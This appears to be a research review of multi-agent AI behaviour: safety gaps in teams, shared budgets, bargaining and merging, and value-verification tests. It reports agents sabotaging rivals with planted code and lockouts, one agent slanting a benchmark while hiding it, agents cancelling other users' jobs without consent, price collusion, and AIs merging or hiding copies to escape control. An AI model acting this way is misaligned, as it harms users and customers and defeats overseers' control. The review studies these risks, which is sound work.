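The news recommender had to choose 50 articles from a pool of 90, half of which were misinformation. The targets were at most 5% misinformation and at least 5 million views, and neither could be met, even if the other was ignored. Only 45 articles were genuine, so any list of 50 had at least 10% misinformation, and the 50 most-viewed articles had only 4.3 million views in total. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, with teams scoring 3 points below single agents on safety. The other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A model's result on one task is therefore a poor predictor of its result on another.

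Responsibility also explains less here. Agents in teams without a remedy noticed harm in only about 7% of runs, and the three behaviours accounted for 16% of the gap between teams and single agents, a share that could be due to chance. Across the models, the gap was 12.4 points. Adding a safety lead alone gained 1.5 points, adding a specification alone gained 5.3, and adding both gained 8.5, about two-thirds of the gap. A safety lead can't act on harm that nobody notices, but something else must account for most of the gap, and the study doesn't identify it.

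Srinivasan and colleagues also repeated the ten consultancy tasks with an ethics lead outside the usual chain of command. For Opus 4.1, this lead alone raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's, and adding a specification raised it further. Opus 4.7 also had some gaps, and the other models had smaller ones. Missing results make some of these comparisons less certain. In the worst case, when Sonnet 4.6 worked alone under prompts that put business first, 124 of 150 runs had no usable score, mainly because the agent produced no proposal.

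### Changed values or task boundaries

A team's agents run the same model as the single agent and serve the same client, so these results need not mean that agents have worse values in a team. In the programming tasks, a simpler explanation is that they stick to the work they were given. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely, and a coder that rewrites its colleagues' modules without permission can also do harm.

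The remedies support this explanation. If the agents had abandoned the goal of patient safety, telling all eight that they were responsible for it should have helped at least as much as telling one. Instead, telling all eight was unreliable, while making one agent the lead often worked. This may be because the job is assigned to the lead alone and the lead has the power to do it. The evidence doesn't settle the matter, since an agent's instructions also help determine its goal. Still, a designer can reassign responsibility much more cheaply than retrain the model.

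Agents can also miss a harm because the subtasks hide it. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone on 43 computer tasks in which an innocent request could lead to harm. It did harm in 27.9% of tasks when given the original request and in 79.1% when given the same request as a list of subtasks. The researchers had picked tasks that the model refused alone but carried out in a team, so the typical effect is probably smaller. Lost context can't fully explain what happened in the sepsis task, where the agents knew both targets.

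Task boundaries explain the consultancy results less well. The communications director wrote the whole proposal but still included plans that a single agent would have refused to write. Shen and colleagues noticed that agents tended to accommodate one another. When one suggested something unethical, others added caveats or compliance paperwork instead of rejecting it. The loan proposal's plans for satisfying regulators fit this pattern. This may happen because agents trained to be helpful treat a colleague's bad idea as a request for help.

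Working in a group doesn't always make models less safe. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) found that councils of models deliberating on medical cases averted some of the harms in individual models' answers, with the largest gains for weaker models. However, GPT-5.2 alone did less harm than a council of faster, cheaper models. Members of a council can all consider the same patient, whereas an agent assigned to code one module may never look at the finished program.

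A safety lead brings a risk too, because it needs wide access to other agents' work. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) checked the full record of what agents did on 210 tasks and found that most violations involved resource access or information passed between agents. A designer could reduce this risk by letting the lead read and test everything but requiring approval for its edits. The sepsis experiments don't show whether this weaker role would work, because their lead could edit any file.

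### Whether the single agent is the right standard

Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent as their target because it resembles a decision-maker who knows the whole situation. But the single agent isn't necessarily right. By the same calculation as before, single agents running Mythos Preview caught at most 75.3% of sepsis cases on average, well short of the 95% target. Teams with a safety lead did better than single agents.

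A program can also score high on safety without making any real decisions. In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, most single agents running Opus 4.5 wrote a simple prompt that tended to result in treatment for every patient. Treating everyone catches every case but costs $4,000 per patient, four times the target. Some teams found cheaper programs that were almost as safe, which a hospital might prefer.

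Another possible yardstick is the developer's own standard. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic's models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith want the model to weigh both ethics and helpfulness, with ethics generally dominating when the two conflict. This favours catching more cases, but it doesn't determine how many unnecessary treatments are acceptable for each additional case caught.

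The client could answer that directly. Treating all 100 patients costs $350,000 more than discharging everyone and saves 28 lives, or $12,500 per life. A hospital that values a life at more than $12,500 would rather treat everyone than no one, provided it has enough beds and treatment doesn't harm people who don't need it. Once the hospital puts a price on a missed case, the two targets become a single world utility. A designer can then score teams and single agents on the same scale, without assuming that either made the right compromise.

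## Competition and compromise between agents whose goals partly overlap

The hospital can decide how much a missed case matters because the whole team works for it. When agents work for different users, there may be nobody with the authority to decide whose job matters more. Whether the users' goals conflict depends on how many resources there are to share.

Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, each have an agent that runs jobs overnight on a shared token budget. Each agent has a main job worth 20 points to its user and an optional job worth 10. Every job takes 50 million tokens and is worth nothing unless it finishes.

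| Budget (tokens) | Best results for Ana, Ben | Best average as a share of the ideal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 million | 30, 30 | 100% |
| 150 million | 30, 20 or 20, 30 | 83% |
| 100 million | 20, 20 | 67% |
| 50 million | 20, 0 or 0, 20 | 50% |

The ideal is again the average if both users could have their favourite outcome at once. Ana and Ben each want the same things in every row, but their goals range from fully compatible to directly opposed. With 200 million tokens, each agent can ignore the other. With 100 million, they can do well by running only the main jobs. But if each agent starts both its jobs at once, the budget runs out with all four half finished, and both users get nothing.

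Spare capacity also reduces the harm from poor coordination. In another of the server tests by Ezaki and colleagues, 16 agents running GPT-6 Luna had four rounds to complete one job each, and the two servers could process 32 jobs in that time. The agents could see how many requests each server had received. All 16 first chose the larger server. The ten that failed all switched to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting then all switched back. This was slow, but every job finished in time.

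Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, argues that the ratio of capacity to agents also determines whether more sophisticated agents help. In the experiment, seven language models repeatedly chose whether to use a resource that could serve between one and six of them. When it could serve less than about half the group, agents that chose at random overloaded it least. When it could serve more than about 60%, a mix of different models that learned from their results almost never overloaded it. However, the random agents succeeded under scarcity partly because they were given the right rate of use in advance (two times in seven if the resource could serve two). The models were also tiny by current standards, with at most 410 million parameters, although Johnson cites a test of the same game in which much larger models did worse.

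### One agent per user, or one for everyone

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared two ways of serving several users who share a resource. A *coordinator* is one agent that serves everyone. In a team, each user has a separate agent, and the agents have no built-in common goal. The researchers tested up to five models in 77 scenarios, which they chose so that current models could easily handle any single request. The scenarios come from four environments:

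- **Shared budget (25 scenarios).** Between four and 16 researchers have jobs to run overnight on one token budget. In one scenario, four researchers' jobs need 288 million tokens and the budget is 100 million.
- **Merge queue (3 scenarios).** Four programmers each want a fix included in the next release, but the shared test machines can't check every fix before the deadline.
- **Clinic (24 scenarios).** Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic. To fit one in, an agent has to move a routine patient and find that patient a new appointment.
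- **Personal assistants (25 scenarios).** A group orders food or books a trip together, and one user has a particular request, such as having only a side dish.

In the shared-budget scenarios, each user's opening message describes deadlines and consequences, and the agents have to work out from these how important each job is. The score is the value of the finished jobs as a percentage of the best achievable value. Some jobs have two stages worth 12 points each, and the second stage needs the first. Others have ten parts whose value falls from 2.6 points for the first to 0.15 for the last, so a good plan may finish a few parts of one job and leave the rest.

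The table shows results for teams whose agents could send messages. The merge-queue score is calculated similarly to the budget score. The clinic score is the percentage of urgent patients who get an appointment in time without leaving the displaced patient unbooked.

| | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
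| Merge queue | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In the personal-assistant scenarios, coordinators honoured the user's request about twice as often as teams did.

Teams did much worse on the shared budget when they couldn't exchange messages, reaching only 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. In the clinic, though, Opus 5 teams did better without messages than with them (81.0% against 69.5% on the runs that both completed). The agents that couldn't exchange messages could still see what others had done through the clinic's calendar and shared patient notes.

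### Idle agents, cancelled jobs and unread messages

Many of the agents with rival users did nothing rather than fight over the budget. With Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in teams of four acted at least once, but only 10% did in teams of 16. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. Larger teams also spent more on work that they never finished. Loyalty to a user can't explain the inactivity, because an agent that never acts fails its own user too. Paliskara and colleagues suggest that no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs should have priority, which resembles what happened in the sepsis teams.

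On average, the GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. Sonnet 5 itself judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against people's. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario.

In the example of Ana and Ben, Ben's agent may be running his optional job while Ana's main job waits. Ana's agent can then raise the total by 10 points by cancelling Ben's job, but Ben never agreed to this and may not accept that Ana's job matters more. A high group score is therefore weak evidence of a fair compromise. Opus 5 agents, which never interfered, also spread the results more evenly among users than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models did.

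In the clinic, missing information caused part of the teams' difficulty. When each patient gave all the relevant facts in a single call, GPT-5.6 Sol's teams scored 92.8%, close to the coordinator's 96.8%. When the facts were spread over two to five calls, the teams fell to 56.9% and the coordinator only to 92.6%. But in 57% of the cases that Opus 5's teams missed when facts were scattered, the agent handling the patient knew everything it needed by its last action. It often booked the patient for a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5 agents tended to suggest a waiting list, self-care or the emergency department.

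The personal assistants often placed an order before reading their messages. In at least 94% of completed team runs, the user's request had been sent to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of runs that agent hadn't yet seen it. When the agent had seen the request, the final order honoured it in 56–68% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 19–36% when it hadn't. In about two-thirds to three-quarters of team runs, an agent made at least one edit that went against the request, such as removing a dish the user had asked for.

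### Remedies that beat the coordinator

For the shared budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. Some leads had sole control over the jobs, while others could only give advice. Every version improved the team's score at every group size. Leads told to rank jobs by value even beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight users, though not in groups of 16.

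In the merge queue, the coordinator almost always merged the more valuable of two fixes first, while teams did so less than half the time. When the researchers told every agent the release manager's order of priority and had a lead drop the last fix, teams of both models reached 97%, ahead of the coordinators. Without a lead, Opus 5 agents did about as well when given only the priority order, and Sonnet 5 agents did about as well when they were also told to drop the last fix.

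Clinic teams beat their coordinators after the researchers told every agent to do three things:

- insist on a same-day appointment for urgent patients;
- act on information about a patient even if someone else's call supplied it;
- make the booking before ending the call.

Opus 5 teams rose to 95.3% and Sonnet 5 teams to 91.8%.

For the personal assistants, letting only a lead place the order was no better than rerunning the failed attempts. With Opus 5, 47% of failed attempts succeeded when rerun with a lead and 46% when rerun without one. A lead can settle priorities, but it can also order too early. A software rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73%.

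These comparisons somewhat favour the teams, because the teams had extra instructions. A coordinator also told to insist on same-day appointments might improve too. Still, the results show that separate agents can serve a group well once they have clear priorities and can hear from one another. But agents from different companies may meet on a platform where nobody can appoint a lead or issue common instructions.

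### Agents as peers

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) examines what agents do when nobody is in charge. In one experiment, three copies of a Claude model each had instructions to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. At first, none knew about the others. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model.

All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They disabled accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival processes and planted harmful code disguised as another agent's work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended either with one agent locking out the others or without a settlement. In 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5, all three agents agreed to a truce, and many agents in truces apologised, removed their harmful code and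 asked for a person to decide. But the Mythos agents often locked out their rivals before making peace, so their greater ability also let them use force more quickly.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict with a contest for the fastest program. The agent assigned the language Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win, and it warned itself in its notes to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The two losing agents conceded, giving up their users' instructions because of a test that a rival had slanted.

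Scarcity also caused problems without any sabotage. When agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, they sent requests as often as 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Peers did better when there was enough work for everyone. Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum look for security flaws in 15 software projects. Agents running Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents assigned to particular parts of the code found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the areas assigned to the independent agents. Within those areas, both methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw, so the group's advantage came largely from being free to search elsewhere.

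The clinic's problem with scattered facts also appeared in a test in which groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, and each agent knew only some of the decisive facts. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups running other models.

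Agents' goals can also overlap at other people's expense. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. They cooperated better than the vending-machine operators, whose agreement soon broke down, but this was worse for customers.

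### A successor with combined goals

A coordinator serves everyone because someone set it up that way, but separate agents could in principle create one themselves. In the 2008 post that compared trade with mergers, Dai proposed that two AIs build a third that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer all their information and property to it. Alternatively, they could rewrite themselves to pursue the combined function. A successor AI would pursue only the goals its makers had agreed on, so it would avoid the cost of supervising employees that a merged company has. Dai thought that a whole society of AIs might merge into a single agent to save the resources they would otherwise use in dealing with one another.

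For Ana's and Ben's agents, the successor would maximise

W = w × (Ana's score) + (1 − w) × (Ben's score)

where w is the weight on Ana's score, between 0 and 1. With a budget of 100 million tokens, W has these values:

| Plan | Ana, Ben | w = 0.5 | w = 0.6 | w = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both of Ana's jobs | 30, 0 | 15 | 18 | 21 |
| One main job each | 20, 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Both of Ben's jobs | 0, 30 | 15 | 12 | 9 |

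The successor runs one main job for each user if w is between 1/3 and 2/3. Above 2/3, it runs both of Ana's jobs and neither of Ben's. Raising w from 0.5 to 0.65 therefore changes nothing, but raising it from 0.65 to 0.7 makes the successor drop Ben's main job. With 200 million tokens, the successor would run all four jobs at any weight between 0 and 1, so the agents would have no reason to disagree about w.

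*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two parties who want a machine to act for both of them. If they agree about the probabilities and the machine can choose between plans at random, any plan that neither party can improve on without the other losing maximises some fixed weighted sum of their utilities. This is a good reason to use a weighted sum. Random choice makes every average of two achievable results achievable too, so on a graph with one party's expected utility on each axis, the achievable results form a shape with no dents. These plans lie on its outer edge, and at any point there one can draw a straight line that touches the shape without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives a pair of weights for which that point has the highest weighted sum.

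The merge-queue teams came close to this arrangement when every agent followed the same order of priority. The agents didn't have to merge into one, and each still had its own user. But a release manager set the order, so the agents avoided the hardest part of a compromise, which is agreeing on the terms.

### Bargaining over the weights

A weight means little until the agents agree on a scale for their utilities. Suppose w is 0.5 and Ben's agent multiplies all its scores by three, which leaves its preferences unchanged. Running one main job each now gives W = 10 + 30 = 40, while running both of Ben's jobs gives 45, so Ben gets the whole budget. The agents could agree to rescale their utilities first, as Sourbut and colleagues do when they measure collective alignment, but they would still have to trust each other's reports.

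Agents also differ in what they can get without a deal. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* cites two classic results on what rational bargainers should agree to. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash derived a solution from general principles: the parties choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over having no deal. The economist Ariel Rubinstein reached essentially the same solution in 1982 by modelling two sides who take turns making offers and lose from delay.

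If Ana and Ben would both get nothing without a deal, the product of their gains is highest when each gets one main job (20 × 20 = 400). But if Ana's agent has already secured enough tokens for her main job, she would get 20 without a deal and Ben would get nothing. Nash's solution then gives Ana an expected 25 and Ben an expected 10, which are gains of 5 and 10. They can reach it by tossing a coin to decide whether to run one main job each or both of Ana's jobs.

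No fixed weight is enough to produce this result. At w = 2/3, the successor rates both plans at 20 and has no reason to toss a coin, and at any other weight it prefers one plan. The agents would have to build the coin toss into the successor. Critch lists both difficulties among the open problems: a weighted sum may leave one side worse off than no deal, and it may not pick out the exact division the parties want.

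The outcome depends on what each side could get alone, so an agent has a reason to exaggerate its alternatives. It may also spend resources on improving them, for example by grabbing tokens before talks begin. Rational agents could skip this race and bargain over its predicted result, but only if they predict the same result. Many models still struggle to recognise false claims. In a test by Anthropic, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

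Dai accepts that AIs will have to bargain but thinks enforcement is usually the larger obstacle. In Dai's example, country A would win a war against country B with probability 0.9, and the war would cost each side $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die and letting A take over B on nine of the results. But if nobody can enforce the deal, A will attack even if it loses the roll. B's chance of being conquered then rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so B has little reason to agree. A merger removes this problem because the successor holds all the resources and neither side can go back on the deal.

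The example shows why enforcement matters, but it assumes that both countries already know the odds. Dai suggested that AIs able to inspect their own utility functions could feed them into a formal bargaining rule, but admitted to not having thought much about it. That would help only if each AI could prove that it had supplied its real utility function.

### Whether agents could merge at all

Readers of Dai's 2019 post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* objected that advanced AIs may have no explicit utility function to combine. An AI's preferences could be spread throughout a neural network, even if it behaves as though it were maximising something. Dai replied that two AIs could find the parts of their networks that encode their preferences and build a successor that maximises a weighted average of those parts' outputs, without anyone having to write the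 preferences down as a formula.

Dai expects any AIs that can't separate their preferences from the rest of the network to lose out to nearly equally capable AIs that can, because those that can would gain more from cooperation. Dai also argues that an AI that improves itself will probably end up storing its values explicitly, since this protects them from accidental change and manipulation. Even if AIs don't store their values this way, they could still negotiate a successor with compromise values, much as two parents raise a child, but more reliably.

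These replies give reasons to expect mergers among some future AIs, but they don't show that the drawbacks would be small. Separable values might come with a larger loss of ability than Dai assumes. Today's language models can't merge their goals this way, although they can agree on shared written instructions.

Each agent would also need proof that the other had kept its side of the deal. Dai proposed in 2008 that they build the successor where both could inspect the work, which seemed easier than verifying an existing AI's program. They could hand over their resources gradually, so that neither risks much at any one step. However, software is easy to copy, so an agent could hand over everything its partner knows about and keep a hidden copy of itself to pursue the original goal.

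Agents that rewrite themselves instead of building a successor might need a trusted third party to check the changes. Dai noted that this process could stop when only two groups remain, because no third party would be left.

If AIs become able to merge, they could be harder to control. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* points out that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it could apparently not merge with one that doesn't. Developers who keep their AIs under control might therefore put them at a disadvantage. Hanson hopes that AIs would respect people's property because they need the same laws to keep peace among themselves. The post questions this because merged AIs would not need such laws.

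### Agents with different beliefs

A fixed weighted sum is no longer enough if the two sides expect different things to happen. Critch gives the example of Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0, the same numbers as in the token example. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green.

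Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. They could instead tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own beliefs, so both prefer this bet to splitting. No fixed weight would make the robot carry out the bet. If Alice's weight is below 1/3, the robot gives Bob the whole cake whatever its colour. If it is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot splits the cake, and if it is above 2/3, the robot gives Alice the whole cake. At the exact thresholds, the robot is indifferent between two plans, but at least one of Alice and Bob still expects less than 27.

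Critch proves that an arrangement with no waste must use each party's own beliefs to judge how well a plan serves that party, and must multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the robot observes. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, their new weights are in the ratio 0.5 × 0.9 to 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.9 to 0.1 after rescaling. Alice's weight is now above 2/3, so she gets the cake.

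If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure, Alice's weight would rise to only 0.6 and the robot would still split the cake. This is right because a bet would be worth only 0.6 × 30 = 18 to each of them. When both have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the fixed weighted sum is correct.

The result contradicts one part of Dai's 2008 proposal, that the merged AI should average the two AIs' beliefs as well as their utilities. A successor built this way with equal weights would split the cake and give up the extra 7 that each side expects from the bet. Dai later suggested that AIs might avoid the problem by using a decision procedure that still works after a merger, but did not work out the details.

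In their 2018 conference paper *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell derived the same rule for shifting weights and built a simple agent to study how it settles such bets.

The proof assumes that both sides know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, one side may have evidence the other lacks. Critch suggests that Alice might then accept a lower weight in return for Bob's information. If Bob's evidence convinced her, they would have nothing left to bet on.

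The weights can also shift a lot very quickly. If the robot divides a cake every day and the first three all look red, Bob's weight falls from 1/2 to 1/730, assuming neither of them revises their beliefs in between. Bob accepted the rule because he expected to win. If he has handed all his resources to the robot, he has nothing left to bargain with when he turns out to be wrong.

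## Testing a partner's values before working together

An agent that bargains or merges with another needs some idea of what the other wants. With a stranger on an open platform it may have very little, and it may have to decide quickly whether to share a user's data or split a job. It can check three things about a possible partner:

- **Identity:** which program it is, and which person or company it acts for.
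- **Capability:** what it can do.
- **Values:** what it is trying to achieve.

An agent that passes one check may still fail another. A booking agent may hold a valid certificate from a well-known company, be excellent at finding flights, and still steer every customer to the airline that pays its owner.

### What agents exchange when they first connect

Before two agents can exchange a task, their software exchanges a short series of messages, called a *handshake*, to set up the connection. *The Cost of Saying Hello* (Varshney, 2026) measured this step in three protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents delegate tasks to one another. The Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) merged into A2A in 2025 but is still in use. Varshney divides a handshake into four phases, none of which deals with goals: finding the other agent, learning what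 it can do, establishing identity and a session, and sending any final signal of readiness.

In A2A, an agent publishes an "Agent Card" at a standard web address that lists its identity, interfaces and skills. Another agent downloads the card and looks for the skill it needs. With a simulated delay of 50 milliseconds per round trip, this took 61 milliseconds, compared with 230 for the older version of MCP, which needs three round trips.

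The identity check is optional. MCP and A2A both support logins or credentials, but the handshakes also worked over anonymous connections in Varshney's tests. The capability check mostly consists of reading the other side's description of itself. In one test, an A2A client downloaded a card that listed protocol version 99.0.0, which doesn't exist, and completed tasks without any warning. This follows A2A's rules, which leave version checks to the server at each later request. Still, a false entry on a card can go unnoticed until something depends on it.

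In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) finds the same gap in a wider range of agent infrastructure, including payment systems and agent marketplaces, where developers have built almost nothing for values and norms. Ruan's checklist comes from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory of what every society needs and may not suit software, but this finding agrees with Varshney's list of phases.

A developer could easily add a line about the agent's values to the card, but giving anyone a reason to believe it is harder.

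### Why a statement of values is weak evidence

An agent that only wants access to its partner's budget will claim to share the partner's goal, just as an agent that does share it will, because the claim is easy to make. If both kinds of agent always make this claim, hearing it should not make the partner more confident that the goal is shared.

Game theorists call messages that are free and unenforceable *cheap talk*. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that how much these messages can convey depends on how close the two sides' aims are. Suppose a scheduler wants to give Ben's agent exactly the share of a token budget that Ben's job needs. Only the agent knows this share, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and the agent wants 10 percentage points more. If the scheduler believed the exact figures the agent reported, the agent would add 10 to each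 one. The scheduler would then subtract 10, the agent would add 20, and the figures would soon become meaningless.

The agent can still credibly report whether the job needs more or less than 30%, though not the exact figure. The scheduler can then allocate the middle of the reported range, which is 65% for "more" and 15% for "less". If the job needs exactly 30%, the agent would like 40%, which is 25 points from either allocation. If the job needs less than 30%, the agent does better with 15%, and if it needs more, with 65%, so the agent has no reason to lie about the range. An agent that wanted nothing extra could credibly report the exact figure, but if it wanted at least 25 points extra, the scheduler could learn nothing from its messages.

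Talk works best between agents whose aims are already close, but the listener doesn't yet know whether they are. A statement is better evidence if a misaligned agent would lose more by making it than an aligned one would, as when an agent puts down a deposit that it forfeits if it breaks the agreement. The listener can also ask questions that agents with different values would answer differently, or read the speaker's program if it has access.

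### Narrowing down values with a few questions

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, proposed a short list of questions that could test any agent's values, much as a driving test checks a driver. They call a robot aligned with a person if its every action is the best one according to the person's *reward function*, a rule that scores each situation. They assume this score is a weighted sum of features.

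Take an agent that tidies a disk, with two features:

score = a × minutes saved + b × files lost

The tester's own weights are a = 1 and b = −50, so the tester would give up 50 minutes to save one file. The agent's weights are unknown, but each choice it makes between two outcomes rules some of them out:

1. *Save one minute and lose no files, or save nothing and lose nothing?* An agent that prefers to save the minute has a > 0.
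2. *Save nothing and lose nothing, or save 30 minutes and lose one file?* An agent that prefers to keep the file has 30a + b < 0, so a lost file matters more to it than 30 minutes.

The tester still doesn't know the agent's weights, but doesn't need to if real jobs never offer more than 30 minutes for each file lost. Every agent that gives these two answers will make the same choices as the tester on those jobs. A question about 20 minutes would add nothing, because its answer follows from the other two. But if a job might offer 40 minutes for a file, the tester needs a harder question, because an agent with a = 1 and b = −35 passes this test and would still delete the file.

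Brown and colleagues do the same thing systematically. For every situation, they compare the best action with each worse one, and each comparison puts one limit on the weights. They then drop every limit that follows from the others, and the remaining limits form the test. The agent must have a definite preference in each comparison. An agent with both weights at zero has no preference between actions, so it would do what the tester wants only by chance.

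In one experiment, a robot crosses an island made of grid squares. The tester's reward is 50 for the goal, −1 for an ordinary square and −50 for water. Two questions are enough to verify any robot that meets the assumptions. One checks that it would rather reach the goal than visit more ordinary squares, and the other that it would rather cross ordinary squares than water.

Most people can't write down their reward function, so the researchers also built tests from comparisons between pairs of driving paths. When a simulated person made the comparisons, the best tests classified every case correctly, and one of them needed only six of the original 100 questions. In a small pilot using real people's comparisons, the test was 72% accurate. The drop suggests that people's preferences are more complicated than a weighted sum, although a pilot can't show by how much.

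They also prove that two test environments can be enough to verify approximate alignment across infinitely many environments with the same reward function. However, the tester must be able to design both environments and see what the agent would do in every possible state of each, which could amount to asking thousands of ordinary questions.

### What the method assumes about the agent

The proofs assume a rational agent, one that always picks an action with the highest score under its own reward function. This assumption lets the tester predict new behaviour from old answers. Brown and colleagues prove that without it, no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment. For example, an agent that errs at random 1% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 100 one-action questions without a mistake.

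The tester and the agent also have to use the same features. Suppose the disk-tidying agent gives weight to whether anyone is watching. If someone is watching during every test question, the tester can't learn this from its answers. Brown and colleagues point to methods that let a robot notice when its features don't explain a person's input and ask for the missing one. These methods help when an honest robot lacks a feature, but not when an agent hides one.

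The assumption that agents answer honestly is the one most likely to fail between strangers. In the island experiment, the robot's answers have no consequences for it. But if passing the test gives an agent access to a budget, a rational agent with other aims will work out which answers pass and give them, so its answers are again unreliable evidence of its aims. Observing the agent's behavior is better than asking it questions, provided that it can't tell the test from real work.

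Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that choosing which questions to ask already requires a theory of values, because the number of possible comparisons is infinite. To learn whether someone values integrity, a tester has to know that it shows up in choices between truth and kindness, or in promises kept under pressure. Choosing questions about minutes and files is easy, but nobody has a complete list of features for a language model, so a tester would have to guess which ones matter.

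### How much a pass should raise confidence

Suppose 90% of the agents on a platform are aligned, in the sense that their aims are compatible enough with the tester's for the job at hand. A test passes 95% of the aligned agents and 20% of the others. Of 1,000 candidates, 855 aligned agents and 20 misaligned ones pass, so the chance that an agent with a pass is aligned is

855 / (855 + 20) = 97.7%

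The rise from 90% to about 98% cuts the risk of a bad partner from one in ten to about one in 44. That would be just enough in the ten-agent stag hunt, where each partner had to be about 97% likely to move.

A fail shifts the estimate more than a pass does. 45 aligned agents and 80 misaligned ones fail, so an agent that fails has only a 36% chance of being aligned. A tester who rejects every agent that fails therefore also loses the 45 aligned ones.

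If misaligned agents learn to pass 95% of the time, 855 aligned agents and 95 misaligned ones pass. Of the agents that pass, 90% (855 / 950) are aligned, the same share as before the test. The pass rate for aligned agents hasn't changed, so a tester who checks the test only on trusted agents wouldn't notice the problem.

Repeating the original test helps if its errors are independent. In that case, a misaligned agent would pass twice only 4% of the time, and two passes would raise confidence to 99.5%. But if the same 20% of misaligned agents pass every time because they have found a way to trick the test, a second round adds no information. The problem is worse when the agents are copies of one model, since a trick that works for one copy probably works for all.

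The 90% share of aligned applicants can change as well. If word spreads that the test is easy to beat and the platform has money to take, more misaligned agents will apply. If aligned and misaligned agents apply in equal numbers, an agent that passes the original test is only 83% likely to be aligned.

### Which partners language models trust

Agents that work with unfamiliar partners today mostly rely on whatever cues are available. Four recent studies examined different cues, and their results seem at first to conflict.

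Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro (2025), in *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust*, told pairs of agents to act as people who put one value, such as tradition or pleasure, far above the rest. Each pair talked for ten turns, either about hobbies or about choosing a home together. Each agent then rated its trust in the other from 1 to 5. Agents playing these roles trusted partners more when their values were similar. In the English conversations about a home, the average rating was 4.5 for agents with identical values, 2.9 for moderately similar values and 2.1 for opposed values. In Japanese the range was much narrower, from 4.2 to 3.4.

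In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite for personality. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 received a task and had to choose one of six partners from short descriptions. The instructions said that the six differed only in personality, not ability. In 150 trials where the choosing agent had no assigned personality, it picked the conscientious partner 69% of the time, the open and imaginative one 22% and the anxious, vigilant one 9%. For creative tasks, it always chose the imaginative partner. It seems to have treated personality as a sign of skill, despite the instructions.

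In another 225 trials, the choosing agent had one of these personalities itself. It picked a partner like itself 11% of the time, compared with 17% if it had chosen at random. The low rate is partly unsurprising, since extraverted and agreeable agents didn't choose their own kind and few other agents chose them either. But if all the agents had chosen as the neutral ones did, they would have picked their own kind 20% of the time. Most of this shortfall comes from conscientious agents, who chose a conscientious partner in only 29% of trials and often looked for an imaginative or vigilant one to make up for what they lacked.

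Nobody chose the agreeable candidate in any of the 375 trials. It was described as reluctant to disagree even when disagreement might be useful, which may have put the others off. Still, it seems strange to pass over a cooperative candidate when a potential partner's values are in doubt.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, looked at trust in a partner's answers. They gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven peers. The groups were AI and human, different model families, or simply "blue" and "green". The table shows how often models gave up their own answer for the wrong one:

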